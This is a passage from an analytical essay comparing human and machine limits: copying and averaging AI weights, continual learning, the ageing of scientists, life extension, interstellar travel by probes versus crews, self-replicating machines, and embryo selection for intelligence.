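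Hinton starts with ordinary computers, which engineers design so that every machine runs a given program in exactly the same way. This takes precise manufacturing and a lot of energy, but it means that the program can still run on other machines when one fails. A machine that learns could instead use cheap, low-power analog parts and learn to exploit the peculiarities of its own hardware. The brain works more like this. But the settings such a system learns are right only for its own hardware, so the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails, which is why Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal.

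On this view, the brain's low energy use and its inability to copy itself have a common cause. Digital computers need more electricity partly to achieve the exactness that makes copying possible.

Averaging corrections also lets copies learn together. The numbers that each copy corrects are called weights, and they set how strongly the units of its network affect one another. If *N* identical copies start with the same weights *w* and each works out changes Δ from different data, all of them then adopt

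*w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ*ₙ*) / *N*.

If a weight starts at 0.50 in two copies of a model, training on contracts might raise it to 0.56 in one copy while training on recipes leaves it unchanged in the other. Averaging the two changes sets the weight to 0.53 in both. With equal amounts of text and the simplest training method, one copy trained on the contracts and recipes together would make the same adjustment. A thousand copies can therefore process a thousand times as much material in the same time, although they do not learn a thousand times as much at each step.

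Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person, which fits the estimate of 6,000 lifetimes. He had already made the central argument in a Cambridge lecture in May 2023, described in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). He also thinks digital machines have a better learning procedure, backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. He knows of no procedure for analog hardware that works as well at large scale. He concludes that large digital systems are probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge.

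The averaging works because each weight does the same job in every copy, whereas the connections in one brain don't match those in another. Even if a surgeon could measure the strength of every connection in a pianist's brain, nobody else's brain would have the same set of connections to adjust. A faster link between two people would not solve this problem, because each brain would still have to learn what the other's signals meant.

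People have to share what they learn by teaching. A student watches and listens to a teacher, then tries to change his own brain until he can produce similar results, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". A piano teacher can say "relax your wrist", but neither she nor the student knows which connections in his brain have to change.

Speech also conveys information slowly. Neil Lawrence's *Living Together* (2017) uses a round figure of about 100 bits per second for human communication, well above Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10. An hour of teaching at Lawrence's rate would convey 45 kilobytes. DeepSeek's larger model has 1.6 trillion weights. If a change to each weight took two bytes, sending all the changes would take about seven hours over an ordinary connection of a billion bits per second and about 8,000 years at 100 bits per second.

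That comparison overstates the machines' advantage, since many of the changes are tiny or redundant. A good teacher also picks the few things a particular student needs to know. "Those berries are poisonous" takes two seconds to say and can save a life. But the warning only helps people who already know what berries and poison are, which takes years to learn.

Averaging the weights of copies that have specialised separately does not always work well, because the copies may have drifted too far apart. DeepSeek trained separate experts in mathematics, coding and other subjects, then trained a single model to imitate all of them. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes building a small model by combining the weight changes of several experts that had started from the same version, then having the merged model learn from teacher models as well. A model taught this way gets more from each lesson than a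 human student does, because it receives the probability that its teacher gave to every possible next word, while a human student hears only the word that the teacher chose.

### What slow communication might be good for

Lawrence's case for the benefits of slow communication starts with a ratio. He divides a system's computing power by the rate at which it can send information, and calls the result its embodiment factor. His rough figures give

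10¹⁸ / 10² = 10¹⁶ for a person, and 10¹⁰ / 10⁹ = 10 for a desktop computer.

If one operation produces one bit, a person would need about 300 million years to report everything her brain computed in one second, and the computer would need ten seconds to report its own computation. Lawrence's later lecture notes, *The AI Moment*, put these times at 5 billion years and 20 minutes. The estimates are very rough, but the gap is so large that the uncertainty makes little difference.

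Lawrence argues that people cope by modelling one another, so they need to speak only when something differs from what the other person would expect. He recounts a scene he heard from the playwright Beau Willimon, in which a man comes home to find his partner sitting silently on the sofa. He knows her mother has been seriously ill, so he goes to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears because she realises he has understood. They exchange hardly any information, but each knows the other well enough to work out the rest.

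Griffiths thinks AI systems that can transfer data directly may never need teaching or language among themselves. He expects a machine that faced all three human limits at once, such as a space probe with little power and a slow connection to Earth, to develop more human traits.

However, a machine can acquire an ability without having faced the problem that led people to develop it. Lawrence accepts in his lecture notes that language models developed something like the cultural ideas people use to describe the world, because they had to reproduce human literature and art. He still thinks computers cannot understand people as deeply as people understand one another. He may be right, but his argument explains why humans needed deep models of other minds without showing that slow communication is the only way to get them.

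### Learning on the job

People also keep learning while they work. Many AI researchers call this continual learning, and Sutton thinks its absence is a basic fault in language models. A new employee gradually finds out what her clients like, who makes the decisions and which rules everyone ignores. Nobody could have taught her all this in advance because, as Sutton says, the world is too big. A language model gets nearly all its knowledge during training. Sutton argues that if a client surprises it, its weights stay the same.

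His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that models do adapt within a conversation. A model working on a mathematics problem may detect an error in its approach and try another. DeepSeek's model can process a million tokens at once, about 750,000 words, or two 40-hour weeks of continuous speech. That is enough to learn a good deal about a client. But after ten years in the job, an employee still has what she learned in her first two weeks. A model that reaches its token limit has to drop some material or rely on notes. A note that a client prefers short letters is useful, but notes are a poor substitute for a skill such as negotiating, which people learn through practice.

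Changing a model's weights after every job would make the learning last, but Sutton points out that training a network on something new often damages what it already knew. A model that spent a month learning to write contracts might get worse at recipes. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old examples into the new training, though this takes more computing. Sutton does not think today's methods reliably make a network apply what it has learned well in new situations. When one does, he gives much of the credit to the researchers who adjust the systems.

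As of 2026, DeepSeek describes its larger working memory as a foundation for exploring "future paradigms like online learning", so it does not claim to have achieved online learning. People therefore still have an advantage in work that depends on years of experience with particular colleagues, customers or machines.

How long humans keep their advantage in learning from less data depends on research that could succeed at any time, and copying would then multiply the effect. Copying also spreads the training data over many running models. If a model trained on 25 trillion words runs as a million copies, that is 25 million words per copy, a quarter of what a 13-year-old has heard.

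Outside the laboratory, confidentiality would still limit what copies of an AI system could share. A law firm would not want a copy that had spent a year on its cases to share what it learned with the copy working for the other side. Much of the most useful experience at work is confidential, so the owners of AI systems might have to keep copies separate even when they could easily merge them.

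## What a short life costs, and whether it can be lengthened

A person can keep learning at work for as long as she stays well, but she has only a few decades to use what she knows, and training takes up much of that time. In *Age and Great Invention*, Benjamin Jones (2008) collected the ages at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors did their most important work. Nobody in the sample was under 19, and only 7 percent were 26 or younger, the age at which Einstein and Paul Dirac made major contributions. The largest group, 42 percent, were in their thirties.

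The average age rose by about six years over the twentieth century. Some of this could simply reflect an ageing population, since a country with more 50-year-old scientists will get more discoveries from 50-year-olds. To separate the two effects, Jones used the formula

*P*(*a*) = *p*(*a*)*x*(*a*) / Σ *p*(*j*)*x*(*j*).

Here *p*(*a*) is the share of the population aged *a*, *x*(*a*) is the average potential of people that age to produce a great innovation, and *P*(*a*) is the chance that a particular innovation came from someone that age. The sum runs over all ages *j*. He took the population shares from the US census, so he could estimate how *x* had changed for American innovators.

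He found that great innovators typically began active careers at about 23 in 1900 and at about 31 in 2000. Their peak age rose from about 30 to nearly 40, and they did not make up for the late start by achieving more in middle age or afterwards. If careers ended at 70, their working lives would have shrunk from 47 years to 39. Longer training seems to explain much of the delay. People also finished PhDs at older ages, and scientists whose training was interrupted by the world wars had to make up the lost time afterwards.

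A late start matters more if people do their best work young. Researchers' output usually peaks in their late thirties or early forties and then falls slowly. Mental speed and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems tend to decline through adulthood, while vocabulary and general knowledge often hold up into the sixties. Ageing therefore probably harms a mathematician's work more than a historian's. Falling output doesn't only reflect declining ability, though, because senior researchers also spend more time running laboratories and sitting on committees.

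### The burden of knowledge

Jones thinks training takes longer because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008), he looked for signs of this among ordinary inventors, using 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999.

The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33 over the period. Among people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors also became more specialised. When someone working alone patented twice within three years, the second patent was in a different technical field a little over half the time, and this share fell by about 6 percent per decade.

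The age figures are the least certain. Jones got birth dates from a public website that matched only 7.5 percent of US inventors, and the sample favours people who had worked independently at some point. The trend remained when he allowed for this.

Drug patents had an average of 2.91 inventors and amusement device patents only 1.41, which makes sense if drugs require more knowledge. Surprisingly, inventors in nearly every field got their first patent at about age 29, though you would expect inventors to start later in fields that take more learning.

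Jones built a model to explain this. It treats the knowledge behind a field as a circle of size *D*, of which each inventor learns a fraction *b*. Learning costs

*E* = (*bD*)^ε, so *b* = *E*^(1/ε) / *D*,

where ε determines how fast the cost rises with the amount learned. An invention needs knowledge from the whole circle, so someone who covers only part of it needs a team of 1/*b* people, rounded up.

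Suppose ε is 1 and a field fills 100 textbooks. An inventor who reads 50 of them covers half the field and needs one partner. A generation later, the field fills 200 textbooks. Her successor studies longer and reads 60, but this covers only 30 percent of the field, so he needs three partners.

In the model, people also choose which field to enter. If one field demanded more study for the same reward, fewer people would enter it, and those who did would face less competition for ideas. People adjust their choices until every field offers the same expected income. People in all fields then choose the same amount of education, and those in harder fields specialise more.

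Jones accepts that each trend could have another cause. For example, doctorates might take longer because academic jobs are scarce, and teams might grow because equipment is expensive. But his best evidence is that inventors became more specialized even as their education grew longer. If the amount to learn had stayed the same, longer education should have made them less specialized.

The burden does not have to grow forever. A scientific revolution could simplify what people need to know. After Kepler's laws, for example, astronomers no longer had to learn the system of circles that Ptolemy had used to predict the planets' movements. New technology could also create enough opportunities that each researcher achieves more despite the longer training. Better teaching would help, but Jones writes that the rate at which people can pass on knowledge "probably faces physiological limits".

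### What outlasts a person

Defenders of tools and culture can reply that an individual's lifespan matters little, because writing, teams and institutions last much longer. Physicists can use Newton's laws centuries after his death, and a laboratory can work on a problem for a century.

The invention of the microprocessor, which Jones retells from a history by Michael Malone, shows how much a team can do and how fragile it can be. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip. Malone thinks that probably only one person in the world did, an engineer named Federico Faggin. Together the three men made the microprocessor, which none of them could have done alone. But if Faggin had died a few years earlier, the other two would have had to wait until someone else worked out the same step.

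Faggin could have written some of his methods down, but people find it hard to put practical skill into words. Even a perfect written record would take time to read. Institutions are good at preserving knowledge, but the knowledge they preserve also lengthens the next generation's training.

Death might even help science. The physicist Max Planck thought that a new theory wins mainly because its opponents die and younger scientists learn it from the start. Studies of scientific revolutions have found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept the new theory. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked instead at everyday research in the life sciences.

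"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" covers 452 leading scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. It uses software that groups papers by subject to find 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compares them with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. Subtracting the change in the second group from the change in the first gives an estimate of the effect of a scientist's death on a subfield.

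After a star died, former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers to begin with, so the two changes nearly match the overall increase of about 5 percent that the study measured:

0.11 × (−20.7) + 0.89 × 8.6 ≈ 5.4.

The overall increase is uncertain enough that there may have been none. The increase among non-collaborators is much clearer, and it was largest, at 38 percent, for papers that ended up among the most-cited 1 percent. Most of the extra papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They took on its central questions but used newer ideas from elsewhere.

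The stars do not seem to have deliberately kept outsiders out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grants for the National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. The effect was larger when the star was especially eminent, and Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders didn't want to challenge such a person.

This is good evidence that death can change a field's direction, but it does not show that science as a whole gains. The newcomers' total output did not rise, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. The collaborators' decline might also reflect the loss of expertise that the star never passed on, although lost funding or interest could explain it too. Azoulay and colleagues call the effect on social welfare ambiguous and warn against applying their results to sciences that are organised differently.

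The effect came mostly from star scientists who died relatively young. When older stars died, little changed, perhaps because their influence had already faded. If that is the reason, a treatment that kept scientists vigorous for another 80 years would be more likely to hold back newcomers than one that merely kept them alive. But a star can also make room for newcomers by retiring or changing subject.

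### Whether people can live much longer

Life expectancy is an average, so it can rise even if adults live no longer than before. Suppose 20 of every 100 people die at birth and the rest live to 80. Life expectancy is 64. If doctors prevent all the early deaths, it rises to 80. Such a change produces more scientists but does not lengthen their careers, and it can happen only once.

Much of the twentieth century's progress was of this kind. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher at the University of Illinois in Chicago, thinks clean water, vaccines and better treatments are now approaching their greatest possible effect, according to TIME. In 2024 he and his colleagues studied countries where people live unusually long. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024) reports that average life expectancy in these countries rose between 1990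 and 2019, though at a slowing rate, while maximum lifespan did not rise. Olshansky and his colleagues expect at most 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men to reach 100, according to sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*, and consider radically longer lives unlikely this century unless medicine can slow ageing considerably.

Whether there is a fixed maximum is harder to say. The longest documented life is that of Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122. A record can stand for decades without marking a limit. If the chance of dying levelled off at one half per year after 110, a person of that age would have a chance of

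(1/2)¹² = 1/4,096

of reaching 122. No age would be impossible, but so few people reach 110 that new records would be very rare. If the risk instead keeps rising, it eventually acts as a limit in practice. Demographers have trouble settling this because they have so few cases, some with unreliable birth records. Neither answer would give people 160-year lives without a change in how they age.

Supporters of life extension think such a change is coming. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* argues that medicine used to treat the diseases of old age one by one, whereas some companies now target the causes of ageing. If they succeed, past trends will be a poor guide. This is fair, and Olshansky's conclusion already allows for it. But the post, from October 2024, concedes that none of these treatments was yet in wide use.

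The drug rapamycin lengthens the lives of laboratory mice. Researchers can establish this in a few years because mice live for only two or three, but a trial to show whether a drug makes people live much longer would take decades. Researchers can look for earlier signs in blood tests or physical fitness, but a drug could improve these without adding many years. As of 2026, the hope of doubling the human lifespan is therefore based mainly on animal studies.

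### What a doubled life would change

The value of a longer life for intellectual work depends on how long the mind stays healthy. A scientist who starts productive work at 31, declines at 70 and dies at 80 has 39 productive years. A treatment that let her live to 160 but did not delay her decline would add none. A drug that prevented heart attacks but not dementia would be close to this case. If the treatment also postponed her decline to 140, she would have 109 productive years. That is 2.8 times as many in a life twice as long, because she would have to train only once.

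Jones found that starting ages were rising by about eight years per century. At that rate, later starts would take almost 900 years to use up the 70 extra years she gained. She would probably also choose to learn more. In Jones's model, inventors spend a constant share of their lifetime income on education, so if they lived longer and earned more in total, they would study more and cover more of their field. Someone could master immunology, then statistics, and still have decades left to combine them. Knowing both fields might matter more than the extra years of output, since such a person could notice connections that two specialists would miss.

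But she would think and read no faster. DeepSeek's training text would take about 6,000 ordinary lifetimes to hear, or 3,000 of hers. Her students would still have to start from the beginning, and they would lose more unwritten knowledge when she died than students lose when a scientist dies today.

The extra years would also arrive slowly. If a 40-year-old scientist received the treatment in 2030, it would add little to her work until 2060, when she would otherwise have begun to decline. If engineers had by then built a machine that could do her job, they could run 70 copies of it for a year and get 70 years of work by 2061.

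## Limits on travel beyond Earth

A short life also limits how far a person can travel. In *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, the astronomer Coryn Bailer-Jones (2026) notes that Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, has taken nearly 50 years to get 172 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is about 1,600 times as far away as Voyager 1.

Travel matters to the argument about succession because most of the energy and raw material that minds could use lies beyond Earth. In TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber points out that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. On the higher of the earlier estimates, a machine would need 100 kilowatts to do the work of one brain. Collectors that turned a third of the Sun's output into electricity could run

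(3.8 × 10²⁶ / 3) / 10⁵ ≈ 1.3 × 10²¹

such machines, which is more than 100 billion for every person alive. If only machines could live out there, they could outthink humanity by weight of numbers, even if none of them was cleverer than a person. Rees calls space the "preferred arena" for machines, since they do not need the Earth's biosphere. The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, adds that the Sun will one day engulf the Earth, so any intelligence that lasts long enough will have to leave.

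Most of the energy in this calculation comes from our own Sun, so a successor could gain an enormous advantage without visiting another star. Interstellar travel is much harder, and the gap between people and machines is wider there.

### The trip to Proxima Centauri

Proxima Centauri is 4.24 light years away. The trip would take about 75,000 years at Voyager 1's speed of 17 kilometres per second, and about 42 years at a tenth of the speed of light.

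Chemical rockets cannot go that fast. A rocket's change in speed is

Δ*v* = *v*ₑ ln(*M*ᵢ / *M*_f),

where *v*ₑ is the speed of its exhaust, *M*ᵢ its mass with fuel and *M*_f its mass when the fuel has gone. The best chemical fuel has an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second. *An interstellar mission to the closest black hole?* (2025) points out that to bring even a single proton to a tenth of light speed this way, the rocket would have to start out heavier than the visible universe.

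Whatever the engine, each kilogram moving at that speed carries

½ × (3 × 10⁷)² = 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules.

A one-gram probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light has 125,000 kilowatt-hours of kinetic energy. That much electricity costs $12,500 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A 1,000-tonne crewed ship at the same speed has a billion times as much energy, equal to about four years of the world's electricity.

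A real launch would take more energy than this, because no engine puts all its energy into the craft. One way to launch a lightweight probe is to attach a reflective sail and push it with a laser. According to Bailer-Jones, a ten-gram sail would have to receive about 11 gigawatt-hours of laser light to reach 8.5 percent of light speed, roughly 12 times the energy it ends up with. The laser would also have to deliver the energy within minutes, before the sail got so far away that most of the beam missed it. Even a 100-gigawatt laser would need an array of telescopes about a kilometre across to focus it, and nobody can build anything close to such a system today.

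Heavier craft would travel more slowly. *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026) uses the rule that, for a given laser, speed falls with the fourth root of the craft's mass. A laser that could send 3.6 grams to Proxima Centauri in 21 years would take about 280 years to send 100 kilograms. If the rule held for a 1,000-tonne ship, the trip would take about 2,700 years.

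A sail also has no way to brake, so a probe would fly past its target in a few hours. That is long enough to take photographs, but settlers have to stop. A rocket that stops needs twice the change in speed, which squares the ratio of its starting mass to its final mass. Daedalus, a fusion rocket that the British Interplanetary Society designed in the 1970s, would have had an exhaust speed of 3.3 percent of light speed. With the same exhaust speed, a ship that weighs 1,000 tonnes without fuel would weigh about 21,000 tonnes at departure if it only had to reach a tenth of light speed, and about 430,000 tonnes if it also had to stop.

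Daedalus would have ignited 250 fuel pellets a second for four years. The National Ignition Facility, the American laboratory that in 2022 first got more energy from fusion than its lasers delivered, was igniting one or two a day.

### What a body needs in space

Radiation is the first problem for a crew. On its way to Mars in 2011 and 2012, the Curiosity rover measured about 1.8 millisieverts a day, and NASA limits astronauts to 600 over a career. At that rate, a traveller would reach the limit in 11 months and receive more than 45 times that dose on the way to Proxima Centauri. The dose would probably be higher between the stars, since Voyager 1 detected more cosmic rays as it left the Sun's influence.

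Shielding helps, but it is heavy. On Earth, about ten tonnes of air lie above every square metre of ground. A spherical cabin 18 metres across has a surface of about 1,000 square metres, so the same protection would require 10,000 tonnes of shielding, ten times the mass of the whole ship in the example.

Weightlessness also harms the body. Astronauts can lose 1 percent or more of their hip bone density each month, although hard daily exercise reduces the loss. The longest continuous stay in space is 437 days, and the trip at a tenth of light speed would last about 35 times as long. A rotating ship could simulate gravity, but it would have to be large, because a small one would need to spin fast enough to make people dizzy.

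A starship would need roughly 5 kilograms of food, water and oxygen per person each day, or 77 tonnes per person over 42 years. Without recycling, supplies for 13 people would account for the entire mass of a 1,000-tonne ship. The International Space Station now recovers about 98 percent of its crew's water, but its food comes from Earth. A starship's crew would have to grow their own food and repair every part of the life-support system for decades without a delivery.

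None of these problems breaks a law of physics. Each solution adds mass, though, and mass is what a starship can least afford.

### Why machines travel more easily

A machine needs no food, air or gravity, so it can be far lighter than a crew and its cabin. Its owners can also switch it off for the trip. After 42 years switched off, it would arrive with its knowledge intact and without having experienced the wait. Genewein and colleagues say that suspending an AI system for long space travel is "much simpler" than suspending a biological mind.

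A speck of dust can destroy a craft travelling at a tenth of light speed, so Bailer-Jones suggests sending hundreds or thousands of cheap probes so that the mission can survive losses. A planner could accept losing half of a thousand identical machines, but could not accept the same losses among settlers.

A digital mind could also travel as a radio or laser signal once a suitable computer had been delivered to the destination. DeepSeek's larger model would fill about 3.2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Bailer-Jones cites two studies of how quickly a probe at Proxima Centauri could send data home. At the slower rate, 266 bits per second, transmitting the model would take about 3,000 years. At the faster rate, 390 million bits per second, it would take 18 hours, but this requires receivers equivalent to a telescope 10 kilometres wide. A transmitter on Earth could use much more power than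 one on a probe, which would help with sending minds outwards, but the signal would still take 4.24 years to reach Proxima Centauri.

Tipler says that AI systems, unlike humans, are adapted to living off the Earth. This is true of some machines, such as Voyager, but today's most capable AI systems run in huge data centres and depend on chip factories that no one knows how to build in space. Cosmic rays damage electronics as well as people. *Applied Astrobiology* (2025) notes that robots can work in a vacuum and other places dangerous to people, but describes even partly self-replicating robots as "far from practical implementation". Until machines can make their own spare parts, they will depend on Earth much as astronauts do.

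### Settling space with machines

Schmidhuber expects machines to overcome this dependence soon. Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* reports that in 2016 he predicted trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050, with AI colonising the galaxy a few million years later, not by the 2050s as the headline states. In the *Moonshot* interview, he shortens the time for colonising the galaxy to a few hundred thousand years. In Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, he says that humans would never be able to settle the Milky Way as machines could.

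The longer figure is easier to defend. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) estimates that a probe would take about 10 million years to cross the galaxy at 1 percent of light speed and about a million at 10 percent. Both times are very short compared with the galaxy's age of about 10 billion years. The forecast for 2050 is much more doubtful because it requires trillions of factories of a kind that nobody has yet built.

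Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate what it would take to send machines to every galaxy within reach. They assume that people will learn, over the next few thousand years, to do anything nature already does, including making things that copy themselves, and that machines can take over any task. Robots would mine Mercury and turn it into solar collectors around the Sun. Each batch of collectors would power more mining, so dismantling the planet would take about 31 years.

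The payload would be a 30-gram replicator, a device that lands on an asteroid and builds whatever it needs, including copies of itself. Armstrong and Sandberg compare it to an acorn, which can weigh just a gram but grows into a tree that makes more acorns. In the fusion version of the plan, fixed launchers near the Sun would fire the probes at 80 percent of light speed. Each probe would weigh 15 tonnes, nearly all of it needed to slow the replicator at the end of the trip.

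Two probes for each of 760 million galaxies would require 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. If the collectors capture a third of the Sun's power and the launchers waste half of that, the time needed is

1.37 × 10³⁰ / (½ × ⅓ × 3.8 × 10²⁶) ≈ 21,600 seconds,

or the six hours of the title.

This figure depends heavily on the replicator weighing only 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg also consider a 500-tonne replicator, based on a cautious design from 1980, which would raise the sunlight collection time for the launches from six hours to 11,400 years. They say a ship carrying human couples and a factory would also count as a replicator, but it would weigh thousands of tonnes and have "a whole host of social problems". At 5,000 tonnes, the launches would take about 114,000 years of collected sunlight. That is still short compared with the life of the Sun, so energy alone does not rule people out. The length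 of the trips is a bigger obstacle, since the farthest would last billions of years.

The calculation shows that known physics allows small self-copying devices to spread very rapidly, but not that anyone can make them. Armstrong and Sandberg allow that the devices could be living cells reprogrammed by people rather than robots. Such a successor would be biological but not human.

### The post-biological universe

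If machines can spread through space this easily, older civilisations may have built them already. The historian of astronomy Steven Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, argues that we may live in a "postbiological universe", where most intelligence has changed from biological to artificial. He credits the physicist Paul Davies and the astronomer Seth Shostak with raising the idea in the 1990s, but thinks nobody had fully worked out its implications. Rees makes a similar suggestion about planets around stars older than the Sun.

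Dick starts from three premises. The first is that some civilisations could be billions of years old, because suitable stars formed long before ours. The second is that a technological civilisation can last well over a century, and probably much longer. The third is that culture changes far faster than biology and eventually overtakes it. He supports the third with his Intelligence Principle, which holds that any society able to increase its intelligence will do so, or fail to do so "at its own peril". He thinks a civilisation that lasts more than a thousand years after entering the computer age will almost certainly have become post-biological.

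If a civilisation is biological for *B* years of a total lifetime *L*, the chance of finding it in its biological stage at a random moment in its lifetime is *B* / *L*. Dick takes *B* as a thousand years and *L* as a billion, and concludes that only one civilisation in a million is biological. If civilisations typically last 2,000 years instead, the figure is one in two. Ours is the only known technological civilisation, and its total lifetime is unknown because it still exists.

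No observations support the argument, since nobody has detected an extraterrestrial civilisation. In a separate article, Dick concedes that neither his conclusion nor the existence of extraterrestrials follows with "deductive rigour". The silence has many possible explanations. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) calculates that civilisations lasting between about 5,000 and 100,000 years could exist without ever finding one another. Civilisations might also choose not to communicate, or ours might be one of the first.

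The lack of any sign of alien civilisations is also a problem for people who expect machines to fill the galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from more than 2.5 million galaxies. As far as anyone knows, none has arrived. Either civilisations that send such probes are extremely rare, or expansion is harder or less attractive than it seems in theory. Dick replies that machines may have a very different psychology from ours, which could explain why we see no sign of them but could also explain almost any other observation.

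The argument is also not independent evidence about our future, because Dick bases his view of what happens to civilisations partly on predictions by Moravec and Kurzweil about AI on Earth. Anyone who doubts those predictions has no reason to accept them for the rest of the universe.

### How people might still go

People could travel more slowly. At 1 percent of light speed, a 1,000-tonne ship would carry a hundredth of the energy, equal to about two weeks of the world's electricity, but the trip would take 424 years. The passengers who arrived would be distant descendants of those who left, and everyone born on the way would live with their ancestors' choice. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) accepts that machines are far ahead in using the resources of space, but sees enclosed habitats for people as a distinct possibility, at least in the solar system. A community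 that had lived in such a habitat for centuries might not find a generation ship so strange.

Hibernation would save food and spare the crew decades of boredom. Bears and ground squirrels hibernate for months, but doctors cannot yet put a person into a similar state for that long. Hibernating passengers would still absorb radiation. Medicine that slowed ageing would also help, since a traveller who expected to live to 160 might consider a 42-year trip worthwhile.

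Frozen embryos weigh almost nothing, and some have developed into healthy babies after about thirty years in storage. Centauri Dreams' *Artificial Intelligence and the Starship* (2019) raises the possibility that an AGI could bring up a generation of humans from embryos after reaching another planet. The AGI would need an artificial womb that can carry a child from embryo to birth, which does not exist, and would have to be a good parent. A machine would also have to reach the planet and prepare it before humans could live there.

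People could also change their bodies to suit space, as Rees expects settlers on Mars to do. Bodies that tolerated radiation better would need less shielding but would still need food and air.

A different reply is that nobody has to reach another star to dominate the Earth. A signal takes more than four years to travel between Earth and Proxima Centauri, so even a brilliant civilisation there would have trouble running affairs on Earth, and people on Earth would have just as much trouble controlling machines they had sent there. Distance is a much smaller obstacle within the solar system, where radio signals from Earth reach the asteroid belt in roughly 10 to 35 minutes. People on Earth already direct rovers on Mars, and they could supervise mines and factories in the asteroid belt in the same way for as long as the machines followed their instructions.

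## How much genetic enhancement and brain implants could add

People who want to keep supervising increasingly capable machines might try to become more capable themselves. Embryo selection is the one genetic method that parents can already buy. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos, and a company can calculate a polygenic score for each one before the parents decide which to implant. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) lists IQ among the traits that the American company Herasight screens for. Its competitor Nucleus Genomics also offers predictions of intelligence.

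Embryo selection lets parents choose among the children they might have had by chance, without altering any DNA, so the possible gain is small.

### Choosing one embryo in ten

The expected gain in IQ points is roughly

15 × *E*ₙ × *r* × 0.71.

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ in the population. *E*ₙ is how many standard deviations above the average the best of *n* random draws typically lies. The predictive strength *r* runs from 0 for a score that can't predict any of the differences in intelligence between siblings to 1 for a perfect score. The 0.71 is the square root of a half, which is included because siblings' scores have half the variance of the population's.

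With ten embryos, *E*ₙ is 1.54. If *r* is 0.43, about the level that companies now claim, the gain is

15 × 1.54 × 0.43 × 0.71 ≈ 7 points.

More embryos add surprisingly little:

| Embryos | *E*ₙ | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 11.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 14.8 |

An eleventh embryo has only a one in eleven chance of scoring higher than all of the first ten, and when it does, the margin is usually small. Choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of ten therefore only about doubles the gain.

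In September 2026, Nucleus announced a gain of 14 IQ points from embryo selection. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos, and that choosing the highest over an average one gains half as much. The relevant figure is 7 points, since nobody would otherwise pick the lowest-scoring embryo on purpose. A 2019 study in *Cell* put the gain at about 3 points, so better scores have more than doubled it in seven years.

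The pseudonymous essayist Gwern calculated in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that selecting from ten embryos would add only about 9 IQ points, even with a genetic score that captured the whole effect of common variants.

Real patients gain less than the formula predicts. They typically have about five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or lead to a birth. If the best of ten fails and the parents use the second best, the expected gain falls from 7 points to 4.6. Most parents also care about health. If they give equal weight to intelligence and three unrelated traits, the gain on each trait is half what they would get by selecting for it alone.

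A gain of 7 points would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 68th, but only on average, because siblings differ for many reasons that no score captures. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, which is typical, the chosen child has about a 69 percent chance of being more intelligent than a randomly chosen sibling would have been. The American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately identify the smartest embryo, and the company said it would appeal.

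Small gains can matter across a population. If every child gained 7 points, about four times as many people would have IQs above 145. But only 2 to 3 percent of American babies are born through IVF. If all those children gained 7 points and their parents were otherwise typical, the number of people above 145 would rise by about 8 percent.

### How well the scores predict

Researchers at Herasight have published a detailed evaluation of the score that the company sells to parents. The researchers all own shares in the company.

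One study used data on 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large British health database, and 736 pairs of American siblings aged nine or ten. Comparing siblings is important because a genetic score can reflect a family's circumstances as well as its genes. Suppose some variants that have no effect on intelligence are common among rich families whose children go to good schools. A score that credited those variants with the effect of the schooling would help to predict which of two strangers did better on a test, but not which of two brothers did.

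In the British sample, the score's correlation with test results was 0.41 across the population and 0.36 between siblings, so the score kept about 88 percent of its predictive strength. In the American sample it kept 96 percent, but that figure is much less certain because the sample included fewer children.

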